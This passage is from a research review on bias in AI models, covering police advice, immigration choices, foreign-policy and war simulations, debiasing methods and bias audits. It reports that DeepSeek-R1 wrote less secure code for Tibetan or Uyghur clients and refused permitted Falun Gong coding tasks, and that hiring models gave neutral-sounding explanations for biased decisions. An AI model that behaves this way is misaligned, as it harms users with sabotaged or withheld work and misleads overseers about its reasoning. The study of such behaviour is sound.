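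The videos came from a collection of more than half a million that Ring users had shared publicly between 2016 and 2020. Jain and colleagues took videos from 2019 in the Los Angeles, San Francisco and New York areas, and kept those that were under a minute long and showed one person. Paid annotators labelled the person's activity, gender and skin tone. Random sampling produced few videos of people with darker skin, so the researchers searched for more by hand, and these made up 15% of the final set. The sample therefore does not represent all the videos Ring users shared, or everything the cameras record.

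The researchers showed each model up to ten frames from each video and asked, in separate prompts, whether a crime was happening and whether someone should call the police. They repeated each prompt three times.

| Answer | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.0 | Claude 3 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A crime is happening | 0.5% | 0% | 12% |
| Call the police | 20% | 46% | 44% |
| Call the police, when annotators saw no crime | 12% | 38% | 43% |

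The models rarely identified a crime, although 39% of the videos showed a theft or an actual or attempted break-in. But they often recommended calling the police. GPT-4 refused to answer the police question about 80% of the time. Its figures exclude those refusals, so they cover only 257 videos.

In a regression that held activity, time of day, gender and neighbourhood constant, darker skin did not make any model significantly more likely to recommend calling the police. Jain and colleagues summarise this as no influence, but their figures show a small effect in Gemini, which was about 6 percentage points less likely to recommend calling the police for people with darker skin and gave more ambiguous answers about them instead. The researchers suspect that developers had already worked hard to reduce skin-tone bias.

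The neighbourhood's racial makeup predicted how often GPT-4 and Gemini recommended calling the police, although the prompts did not mention the location. The researchers matched each video to census figures for its area. In the regression, a rise of 10 percentage points in the share of white residents was associated with a fall of about 3 points in GPT-4's chance of recommending a call to the police and 1.6 points in Gemini's. The association for Claude was weaker and could be due to chance.

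The evidence of bias in Gemini depends heavily on what the regression holds constant. Without adjustment, Gemini recommended calling the police for 47% of videos from mostly white areas and 45% of videos from other areas. For videos that showed a crime, the rates were 65% in mostly white areas and 52% elsewhere. GPT-4's unadjusted rates, 17% in mostly white areas and 25% elsewhere, do agree with the regression, but they come from the few videos for which it gave an answer.

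The models may have reacted to the buildings or the street, so these figures don't show that they recognised a neighbourhood's racial make-up. People in different areas may also share different kinds of video, and six activity labels cannot capture all those differences. For example, GPT-4 mentioned delivery workers more often in videos from mostly white areas, which could be a biased guess or an accurate description.

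Developers have since replaced all three models. Guey and colleagues' audit included newer versions from the same companies, but it used written calls, so it did not test whether the association with neighbourhood persists. Jain and colleagues did not test any base models.

### Image prompts about crime and terrorism

The best-known early evidence about crime and terrorism in image generators comes from *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022). The researchers used Stable Diffusion to generate 100 face photos for each of ten kinds of person. The prompt "a terrorist" produced brown faces with dark hair and beards. "A thug" and "a person stealing" produced dark-skinned faces with features stereotypically associated with Black people, and "an illegal person" produced brown faces. The researchers described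 the images for these prompts and printed random samples, but did not count how many showed each group, so the results show the direction of the stereotypes better than their strength.

Tests of later generators show that some of these associations have changed:

- **"Illegal person".** The shift towards Asian faces that Wu and colleagues found was large, from none of the images in Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 67% in SD-XL.
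- **"Thug".** *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators* (2025) reports that SD-XL showed a Black face in all four of its images, while Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux were clearly less biased.
- **"Gang member" and "felon".** Ding and colleagues found that their composite SD-XL portraits for these two roles had darker skin, while those for professional roles had lighter skin.

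Results conflict on how image models depict a "terrorist". According to *Using LLMs as prompt modifier*, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux covered the person's face, so the image gave no sign of ethnicity. Porikli and Porikli found that Flux-1 still associated terrorist prompts with Middle Eastern people. The two tests may have used different prompts or classified people with covered faces differently.

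Pre-training is a more likely source of the association here than in the tests of assistants, because Bianchi and colleagues tested a general Stable Diffusion model that others built on. But they did not check how the model's training images depicted terrorists, and the association could also have entered through the text encoder.

### Choosing between immigrants

In the available experiment on border decisions, models showed less bias against some nationalities than people did. Mao and Zhao (2025), in *Digital Gatekeepers*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 choose one applicant from each of 10,000 pairs of imaginary applicants for admission to the United States. The applicants varied in nine ways, including gender, education, occupation and country of origin. The design copied an earlier experiment with human participants, so the researchers could compare the models' choices with people's.

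They estimated a coefficient b for each characteristic. If two applicants differ only in that characteristic, the probability of choosing the one who has it is:

p = e^b / (1 + e^b)

The table converts published coefficients into probabilities. A coefficient of zero gives 50%, meaning the characteristic makes no difference. For Iraqi applicants compared with Indian ones, the coefficient was −0.63 for people and +0.36 for GPT-4.

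| Chosen applicant | Other applicant | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From Iraq | From India | 35% | 48% | 59% |
| From Sudan | From India | 42% | 48% | 58% |
| From Germany | From India | 55% | 61% | 57% |
| From Mexico | From India | 51% | 47% | 44% |
| Man | Woman | 47% | 42% | 37% |
| Has a job contract | Will look for work | 65% | 91% | 99% |
| Doctor | Janitor | 68% | 88% | 94% |

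GPT-4 favoured Iraqi and Sudanese applicants over Indian ones, while people did the reverse. It also favoured women more strongly than people did, and applicants with a job contract or a prestigious occupation much more strongly. Mao and Zhao see this as favouring privileged groups. An immigration system may legitimately consider employment, but such a strong preference would disadvantage groups with fewer job opportunities even if nationality didn't affect the model's output.

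When the researchers asked the models to explain their preferences, the explanations were more stereotyped than the choices. Both models rated Germany and France highly and suggested that applicants from Iraq, Sudan and Somalia might need extra security checks. The choices are better evidence of how the models would sort applications, because a model's explanation may not describe what determined its choice.

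Both models are now old, and the experiment used one set of instructions. Mao and Zhao attribute the remaining bias to training data, but they did not test a base model or change any training data.

### Advice to governments and armed forces

Some models give different advice to different countries in the same situation. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, tested seven models on 400 scenarios written by experts. In one scenario, a country has rejected a border treaty, and the model must advise it to accept the existing border or occupy the disputed land. The researchers created 66,473 questions by putting different countries into the scenarios.

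The models often recommended less escalation and intervention to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

These differences are harder to judge than a change in a patient's diagnosis. Countries have different allies and military strength, so giving them identical advice might be wrong, and Jensen and colleagues stress that the questions have no correct answers. The countries did not appear equally often in every scenario. In one about intervening abroad to protect business interests, the United States was the possible intervener in six of nine pairings, Russia in two and China in none. Comparing simple averages for each country would therefore partly compare different situations.

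The location of a conflict had little measurable effect in simulated wars. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 control countries in 90 simulations. Each simulation used the same scenario, set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. Each turn, the models chose three actions from a list ranging from diplomatic messages to strikes on hospitals.

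| Model | Civilian targets struck per simulation | Simulations with at least one such strike |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 3.47 | About two thirds |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | About one third |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.90 | About one sixth |

The region had no significant effect on the number of civilian targets struck, but it had some effect on strikes against targets with both civilian and military uses, such as ports and power stations. Gemini struck these 1.82 times as often in the Middle East as in the South China Sea, and 1.56 times as often in Eastern Europe as in the South China Sea. With only ten simulations for each model in each region, the study could easily have missed moderate regional differences in strikes on civilian targets. Half of the 30 available actions were strikes, which may also have encouraged violence.

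*Poli-Bias* (2026) describes a test that swaps the countries in an account of a conflict and compares the model's two analyses. A model might call the same action a "security operation" by one country and an "invasion" by another. For some models, much of the difference arose because they refused the task or rejected the scenario's premise for only one of the countries. An intelligence analyst would then get an answer about one side and none about the other. A test that discarded refusals would miss this.

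Small changes in wording can also alter a model's advice, so a difference between two countries may not reflect a stable preference. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) therefore repeats its questions and randomises the order of the possible answers.

Neither Jensen and colleagues nor Drinkall compared a finished model with its base model. The models might have learned from news and history during pre-training that some countries intervene more often, or the difference might have come from post-training.

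### Political words and insecure code

A model's bias can also affect the security of the software it writes. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, reports that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned topics that are politically sensitive in China. CrowdStrike ran the model's published weights directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not have affected the results.

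The researchers used 50 coding tasks and 121 descriptions of the customer, such as a financial institution in Taiwan or an organisation run by Uyghurs. They sent each combination to the model five times, or 30,250 prompts in total. They used another language model to rate the security of the code. Its judgements about whether code was vulnerable agreed with a human expert's in 91% of 85 sampled answers.

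When the prompt had no added description, 19% of the answers contained vulnerable code. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure was 27.2%, a relative increase of about 43%. In a more complex task, building a website for Uyghurs, the model repeatedly left out login checks, so anyone could open the administrator's page. A similar request for a football fan club produced less serious flaws.

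The size of the Tibet effect is uncertain. Each description had only 250 answers, and CrowdStrike highlighted one result out of more than a hundred, so chance may have made the effect look larger than it is. The general pattern is more convincing, because several politically sensitive terms, including Tibet, Uyghurs and the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong, significantly increased the rate of vulnerable code.

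DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong. In some cases, it wrote a full plan for the task in its reasoning, then refused. Western models almost always wrote the code.

CrowdStrike suggests that DeepSeek may have trained R1 to follow Chinese rules on political content, and that this training accidentally linked certain groups with bad behaviour in general. It calls this a possible case of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow behaviour causes it to behave badly in unrelated tasks. If so, the association came from post-training, but CrowdStrike did not test R1's base model, so it could also have come from censored or hostile text in pre-training.

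Such a bias may spread when one model is trained on another's answers. DeepSeek trained a version of Meta's Llama on R1's answers, and the resulting model, which is smaller than R1, often showed the same biases more strongly. If the original Llama did not have these biases, they must have come from R1's answers rather than Llama's own pre-training. CrowdStrike tested a Western model of the same size but did not name it, so the comparison cannot show whether the original Llama had them.

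### What a base-model comparison could show

Guey and colleagues offer two explanations for why religious cues had a larger effect than race in the police dispatch results. Developers may have concentrated on racial bias in post-training, or words such as "turban" may appear in a narrower range of contexts in pre-training text than "Black man" does. Testing a base model could help distinguish these explanations, because it should react to race about as strongly as to religion if the first is right, and more strongly to religion if the second is.

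A base model may not follow the dispatcher's instructions, but researchers could give it a call transcript and compare the probabilities it assigns to the five priority levels as the next words. Hofmann and colleagues measured verdicts in imaginary criminal cases in a similar way, and their dialect tests included models that were not trained on human feedback. Those tests are the closest evidence of pre-training bias in a criminal justice task, although they used isolated tweets rather than case files.

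Even if the base model is biased, some of the bias in a police force's finished system could come from fine-tuning. A dispatch model would most obviously be fine-tuned on old call records and the priorities that dispatchers assigned, and Guey and colleagues cite evidence of racial and socioeconomic bias in those decisions. Fine-tuning on these data might train the same bias into the model again, as in Steed and colleagues' classifiers.

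Drinkall tested only general models available to the public, but also lists Defense Llama, a version of Meta's Llama 3 that Scale AI fine-tuned for military planning. Giving Llama 3 and Defense Llama the same scenarios would show which preferences survived that fine-tuning.

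## What reduces inherited bias, and at which stage?

The largest measured reductions in bias come from the last stages, when developers edit a finished model's activations or add instructions to its prompt. Instructions are less reliable than edits to activations because they can stop working when the prompt becomes longer and more realistic. Filtering pre-training data could in principle prevent a bias from forming, but no filter tested so far does this consistently.

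### Filtering pre-training data

Before pre-training, a developer can remove documents by source, by a classifier's score or with a list of banned words, so that the model doesn't learn stereotypes from them. *Algorithmic Bias, Generalist Models, and Clinical Medicine* (Keeling, 2023) gives the example of the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, a web collection of 156 billion word-pieces that its creators filtered with a public list of obscene words.

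Filtering had no consistent effect on bias in the 25 data recipes that Yahia and colleagues compared, and removing one source can even seem to make some biases worse. The CrowS-Pairs score for physical appearance and the StereoSet score for religion both rose no matter which source the developers left out of one collection, Dolma 1.7. However, all these comparisons use the same unfiltered model as the baseline, so if its scores were low by chance, every removal would appear to increase the bias.

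Filtering's main failure is that it also removes text by and about the groups it is meant to protect. The obscenity list includes "twink", a slang term for some young gay men, so the filter can exclude LGBTQ+ websites. Keeling warns that the model then learns less about those communities. It may also become worse at recognising abuse. A therapy chatbot trained without any sexual text could not discuss sex.

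Developers also don't know what data to aim for, and in *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) describe this as an open problem. Suppose a developer wants an image generator to show the same share of women in each occupation as in the American workforce. Matching those shares in the training images is not enough, and no existing training method produces the desired result.

### Debiasing before fine-tuning

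Another approach is to train a bias out of a model before others fine-tune it. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* was an early test of whether such a correction survives. The researchers first trained RoBERTa to detect hate speech while discouraging it from relying on words such as "Muslim". They did this by adding a penalty to the training objective:

penalty = α × Σ φ(w, x)²

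Here φ(w, x) is the change in the model's prediction for text x when the word w is deleted, and α sets the strength of the penalty. They then replaced the last layer and fine-tuned the model on other hate-speech data without the penalty.

The data came from Gab, a social network, and Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. The table shows the total difference between each identity term's false alarm rate and the overall rate, added up across all the terms. A lower total is better.

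| Training | Gab, then more Gab | Stormfront, then Gab | Gab, then Stormfront |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final dataset only, no debiasing | 21.5 | 20.0 | 11.5 |
| Both datasets, no debiasing | 17.7 | 14.0 | 8.3 |
| Both datasets, debiasing on the first | 10.0 | 12.2 | 6.9 |
| Final dataset only, with debiasing | 4.8 | 4.2 | 3.8 |

The effect of debiasing clearly persisted when both datasets came from Gab. When the second dataset came from a different site, about three quarters of the improvement also appeared without debiasing, so that share came from the extra training. The remaining improvement was small compared with the variation between runs.

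Debiasing during the final task worked much better than early debiasing, but it lowered the classifier's accuracy score (F1) on the full Gab dataset from 49.6 to 43.4. Early debiasing caused no such drop.

Debiasing fails mainly when later training undoes the correction or adds new bias. In a task of matching pronouns to people, training first on biographies increased gender bias, and debiasing at that stage prevented only about half of the increase. Freezing the debiased weights did not reliably help, and it increased bias in two of three tests.

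These were small classifiers, so the results are mainly of historical interest. They do suggest that a hospital still needs to test the version it will use, even if the supplier claims to have debiased the model.

### Balanced data and clinicians' judgments

Balancing the fine-tuning data can reduce inherited bias by making group membership useless for the task. This worked for Wang and Russakovsky's image classifiers but not for text classifiers trained on biographies, which probably differ by gender in more than their pronouns.

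Medical notes could cause the same failure. Keeling cites evidence that negative descriptions, such as "non-compliant", are more common in the records of Black patients. A model fine-tuned to predict violence might have learned in pre-training to associate such words with violence. It could then overestimate the risk of violence from Black patients even if the fine-tuning data had the same number of records from each group.

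A hospital could instead fine-tune the model on clinicians' judgments of its answers. Google did something similar for LaMDA, an earlier chatbot. Crowdworkers discussed sensitive topics with it, tried to provoke inappropriate answers and labelled the results. LaMDA then learned to predict which of its answers were inappropriate, so that it could screen them out.

**This is expensive in medicine because experts have to do the labeling.** Keeling expects that a therapy chatbot would need mental health professionals for this. If two clinicians each spent five minutes per answer on 10,000 answers, they would need almost 1,700 hours in total.

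**Fine-tuning on clinicians' corrections is also an incomplete fix.** Clinicians can correct only the failures they find, and patients will raise many subjects that the clinicians did not test. Clinicians' judgments also reflect their own values and possibly their biases. For example, a chatbot might tell a patient that an HIV prevention drug is likely to cause a "mild" reduction in kidney function. Whether that risk is small enough to ignore depends on the patient's priorities, so a clinician's approval does not make the word "mild" neutral. Keeling makes a conceptual argument and does not measure how much bias this fine-tuning removes.

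### Preference training

To reduce bias through preference training, a developer gives the model pairs of answers and trains it to prefer the less stereotyped one. *BiasFreeBench* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with seven others on models that had already been through post-training.

Their first test used short questions with too little information to answer. One says that a person who jogs after work and a person who uses a wheelchair share an office, then asks who is productive. The score is:

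score = (answers against the stereotype + answers that nobody can tell) / all answers

The second test measured the share of unbiased replies at the end of five-turn conversations. The table averages the published scores for the four models on which the researchers tried every method.

| Method | What it does | Short questions | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 58% | 69% |
| Self-help | The model rewrites the prompt to remove bias, then answers it | 88% | 76% |
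| Task vector | The developer subtracts a learned bias from the weights | 83% | 74% |
| Chain of thought | The prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning that avoids bias | 81% | 95% |
| Self-reflection | The model checks and revises its first answer | 75% | 87% |
| Self-awareness | The prompt warns the model about bias | 66% | 91% |
| DPO | Trains on pairs of better and worse answers | 62% | 74% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Trains on unbiased answers only | 56% | 74% |
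| Safe RLHF | Rewards helpfulness and penalises harm | 44% | 60% |

DPO improved the scores by only 4 or 5 points, and Safe RLHF made them worse. Xu and colleagues suspect that rewarding helpfulness made the models more decisive, which led them to name a person when they should have said that nobody could tell. More encouragingly, DPO worked about as well when trained only on gender examples as when trained on every type of bias.

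The comparison may underestimate preference training, because the DPO examples came from StereoSet, where models continue a text, while the tests used questions. Examples that better match the task might reduce bias more. But preference training can also fail by correcting only the kinds of bias that its examples reveal, as seems to have happened with prejudice against African American English.

### Editing and steering a finished model

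Some methods change a finished model directly. To make a task vector, a developer fine-tunes a copy of the model to give biased answers, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction:

edited weights = original weights − (biased weights − original weights)

This was the best of the training-based methods on short questions, but it damaged the models. On a test of cause and effect with two possible answers, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 94% to 60%, not far above guessing. The other three training methods changed its accuracy by at most three percentage points.

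Steering leaves the weights alone and changes the model's activations while it runs. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used it on models that decided which job applicants to interview. At each layer, they compared the average activations for texts about two groups, such as men and women. The difference gives a direction u, scaled to a length of 1. They then moved every activation v to the midpoint between the groups along that direction:

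new v = v + (b − v · u) × u

Here v · u is the activation's position along the direction and b is the midpoint. If the average position is 3 for men and 1 for women, every activation's position is set to 2, so later layers can no longer use that direction to tell men from women.

Steering reduced the gap in interview rates between groups from as much as 12 percentage points to less than 2.5, and usually to less than 1. General knowledge scores fell by less than 0.5% in two models and by 1% to 3.7% in versions of Gemma 3. Steering worked on real CVs even though the directions were found using simple artificial texts. It also reduced bias when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network.

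This is the strongest result for any method here, but it comes from hiring. The main danger in medicine is removing information that doctors need. A patient's sex should not affect how much weight a model gives reported pain, but it matters for pregnancy or ovarian cancer. Steering also requires access to a model's activations, which companies usually don't give to customers.

### Instructions at the time of use

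Instructions are the easiest remedy to apply. In BiasFreeBench, chain-of-thought prompting scored best for most of the seven models on both tests. Larger models benefited more from prompting, while training-based methods worked about equally well at every size. Telling a model which patient to describe can also reduce bias, as it did for patients' gender in the French clinical cases.

BiasFreeBench may favour instructions, because its short questions never contain enough information for a definite answer, so an instruction that makes a model more hesitant will raise the model's score. The test cannot show whether the model would also hesitate over a patient whose notes do support a decision.

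The main weakness of instructions against discrimination is that they can stop working in realistic conditions. Karvonen and Marks gave models four different warnings against discrimination. In simple tests, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed little bias. But gaps of up to 12 points appeared despite the warnings when the prompt also included details such as a company's name, location and culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

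When asked to explain their reasoning, the models produced neutral-sounding explanations for biased decisions. Chain of thought may improve answers to questions about stereotypes, but a hospital cannot rely on it to reveal bias in a decision.

### When a correction goes too far

In Karvonen and Marks's tests, the bias that appeared in realistic prompts always favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. This could be over-correction, in which an attempt to remove one bias creates the opposite one. BiasFreeBench would not detect over-correction, because a model that always chose the person who defies the stereotype would score 100%.

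Google's Gemini image generator is the best-known example of over-correction. In February 2024, users who asked for German soldiers from the Second World War or America's founding fathers received pictures of people of several races. Google suspended the generation of images of people. It said it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong. It also said the model had become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

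OpenAI had earlier tried to correct DALL-E 2, which showed mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO". According to Biderman and colleagues, the company secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts, which left the underlying bias in place. This correction may suit a prompt for a generic CEO, but it produces errors when the prompt refers to a particular time or place.

In August 2024, Google began to let users generate images of people again with a newer generator, Imagen 3, starting with paying users. Google described technical improvements and more testing, but not how the new system would decide when to vary race or gender. In Balestri's test, a later model, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image, still mostly showed white women by default.

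Over-correction need not come from post-training alone. Gadhia and colleagues found that post-training made OLMo 3 write about women more often, but in their preliminary test of 84 occupations, the base model already overrepresented women in nearly all of them compared with workforce figures.

### Should developers act early or late?

Biderman and colleagues argue that developers rely too much on fixing models after training and should instead find out why unwanted behaviour develops. They cite studies in which safety training failed after further fine-tuning on harmless data, or when users wrote a request in the past tense or in a less common language. Yahia and colleagues also call for action during pre-training, because post-training left the biases they measured largely unchanged.

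The opposing view is that developers should reduce harm with whatever works now, because people already use these models. Supporters can cite the steering results and Young and Matthews's finding that race and sex had almost no effect on pain treatment in newer models. Biderman and colleagues accept that short-term fixes are often necessary, but want research on training to supplement them with more robust methods.

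The disagreement depends partly on whether developers can predict how people will use a model. A late correction can work well for a known decision that a hospital can test, such as whether to order a scan, but it is less convincing for a general assistant, whose users will create situations nobody tested. However, the case for acting early has yet to be demonstrated, since none of the 25 recipes produced a model close to unbiased on both sentence tests.

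One possible compromise is to monitor bias during pre-training and change the data if the bias grows. In OLMo 2, most of the increase in bias came in the first 7% of pre-training, so a developer could perhaps compare several training recipes without completing each run. This would help only the few organisations that pre-train models. A hospital or police force has to choose among existing models and test the result.

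### A worked audit

Suppose a hospital has fine-tuned an open assistant on its emergency notes to recommend whether a patient needs a CT scan. An auditor wants to know whether it treats women and men alike, and whether any difference was already in the base model.

The auditor chooses equal shares as the yardstick and uses only cases in which clinicians agree that sex should not affect the decision, such as certain head injuries. Abdominal pain would be a poor choice because a possible pregnancy can affect the decision. For a police dispatch model, the auditor would also have to decide whether a higher priority benefits the caller or burdens the person reported.

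The auditor builds minimal pairs, in which each case has a male and a female version. The cases are new, because models may have been trained on published ones. Miao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Minimum Information about CLinical Artificial Intelligence Checklist for Generative Modeling Research*, warn that almost all public datasets are in the training data of generative models. The cases should include the hospital's full instructions and realistic notes, since Karvonen and Marks found biases that simpler tests missed.

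The auditor tests the base model, the assistant and the fine-tuned model in the same way. Each case ends with "CT scan needed:" and the model chooses between "yes" and "no" according to their probabilities, a format that works for the base model too. The auditor also tests the fine-tuned model's normal written answers to see what doctors would see, and repeats some identical prompts to measure how often answers change by chance.

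**Run enough cases.** Suppose the auditor wants to detect a difference between scans for 20% of women and 25% of men. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power), with a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. The number of outputs needed for each sex is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and 0.84 to 80% power. With p₁ = 0.20 and p₂ = 0.25:

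n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1875) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,090

These outputs must be independent. Running 109 cases ten times each would also give 1,090 outputs, but answers to the same case tend to agree. If their correlation were 0.5, the 1,090 outputs would provide only as much information as about 200 independent ones. Writing more cases is therefore better than repeating a few.

Pairing can reduce the number needed, because the auditor can count how often the answer changes within a pair. If 7% of pairs led to a scan only for the man and 2% only for the woman, about 280 pairs would be enough.

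**Compare the gaps.** The table shows how the auditor might interpret three possible results.

| Gap in the base model | Gap in the fine-tuned model | Likely explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 5 points | Bias transfer, though the notes may have taught the same bias | Fine-tune a different base model on the same notes |
| None | 5 points | Post-training or fine-tuning added the bias, or brought out a hidden tendency | See whether the assistant has the gap, and compare scans for similar men and women in the notes |
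| 5 points | None | Later training removed the bias, or only the response to a stated sex | Repeat the test with indirect clues, such as names |

To show that fine-tuning shrank a gap, an auditor has to test the change itself, because a gap can be significant in the base model and non-significant in the fine-tuned model without having shrunk. Testing the change takes more data than testing either gap alone. If the outputs are independent, detecting a fall from 5 points to zero would take about 2,100 outputs per sex from each model.

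### Reporting the results

MI-CLAIM-GEN, a checklist by Miao and colleagues, sets out what a study of a clinical generative model should report. Under the checklist, researchers should name the base model, describe the sources of all training data, report patients' demographics and publish every prompt they tried. They should also test performance in different groups where possible. The checklist includes minimal pairs as one way to examine a model's behaviour.

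The checklist gives an example summary for an imaginary sepsis model. The summary describes how a general base model was further pre-trained on clinical notes and then fine-tuned on 50,000 emergency visits. It also includes a warning that the model may miss sepsis in patients from underrepresented racial and ethnic groups.

These details would help an outsider look for the source of a bias, but the checklist does not include the base model's bias results. Its item on bias covers whether researchers discussed, identified or mitigated it, so a study could report only that they discussed it.

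The example summary recommends that an expert review 50 random outputs each week. Reliably detecting a difference between 20% and 25% requires 1,090 outputs for women and 1,090 for men. If each week's sample were split evenly between them, collecting that many would take about 44 weeks.
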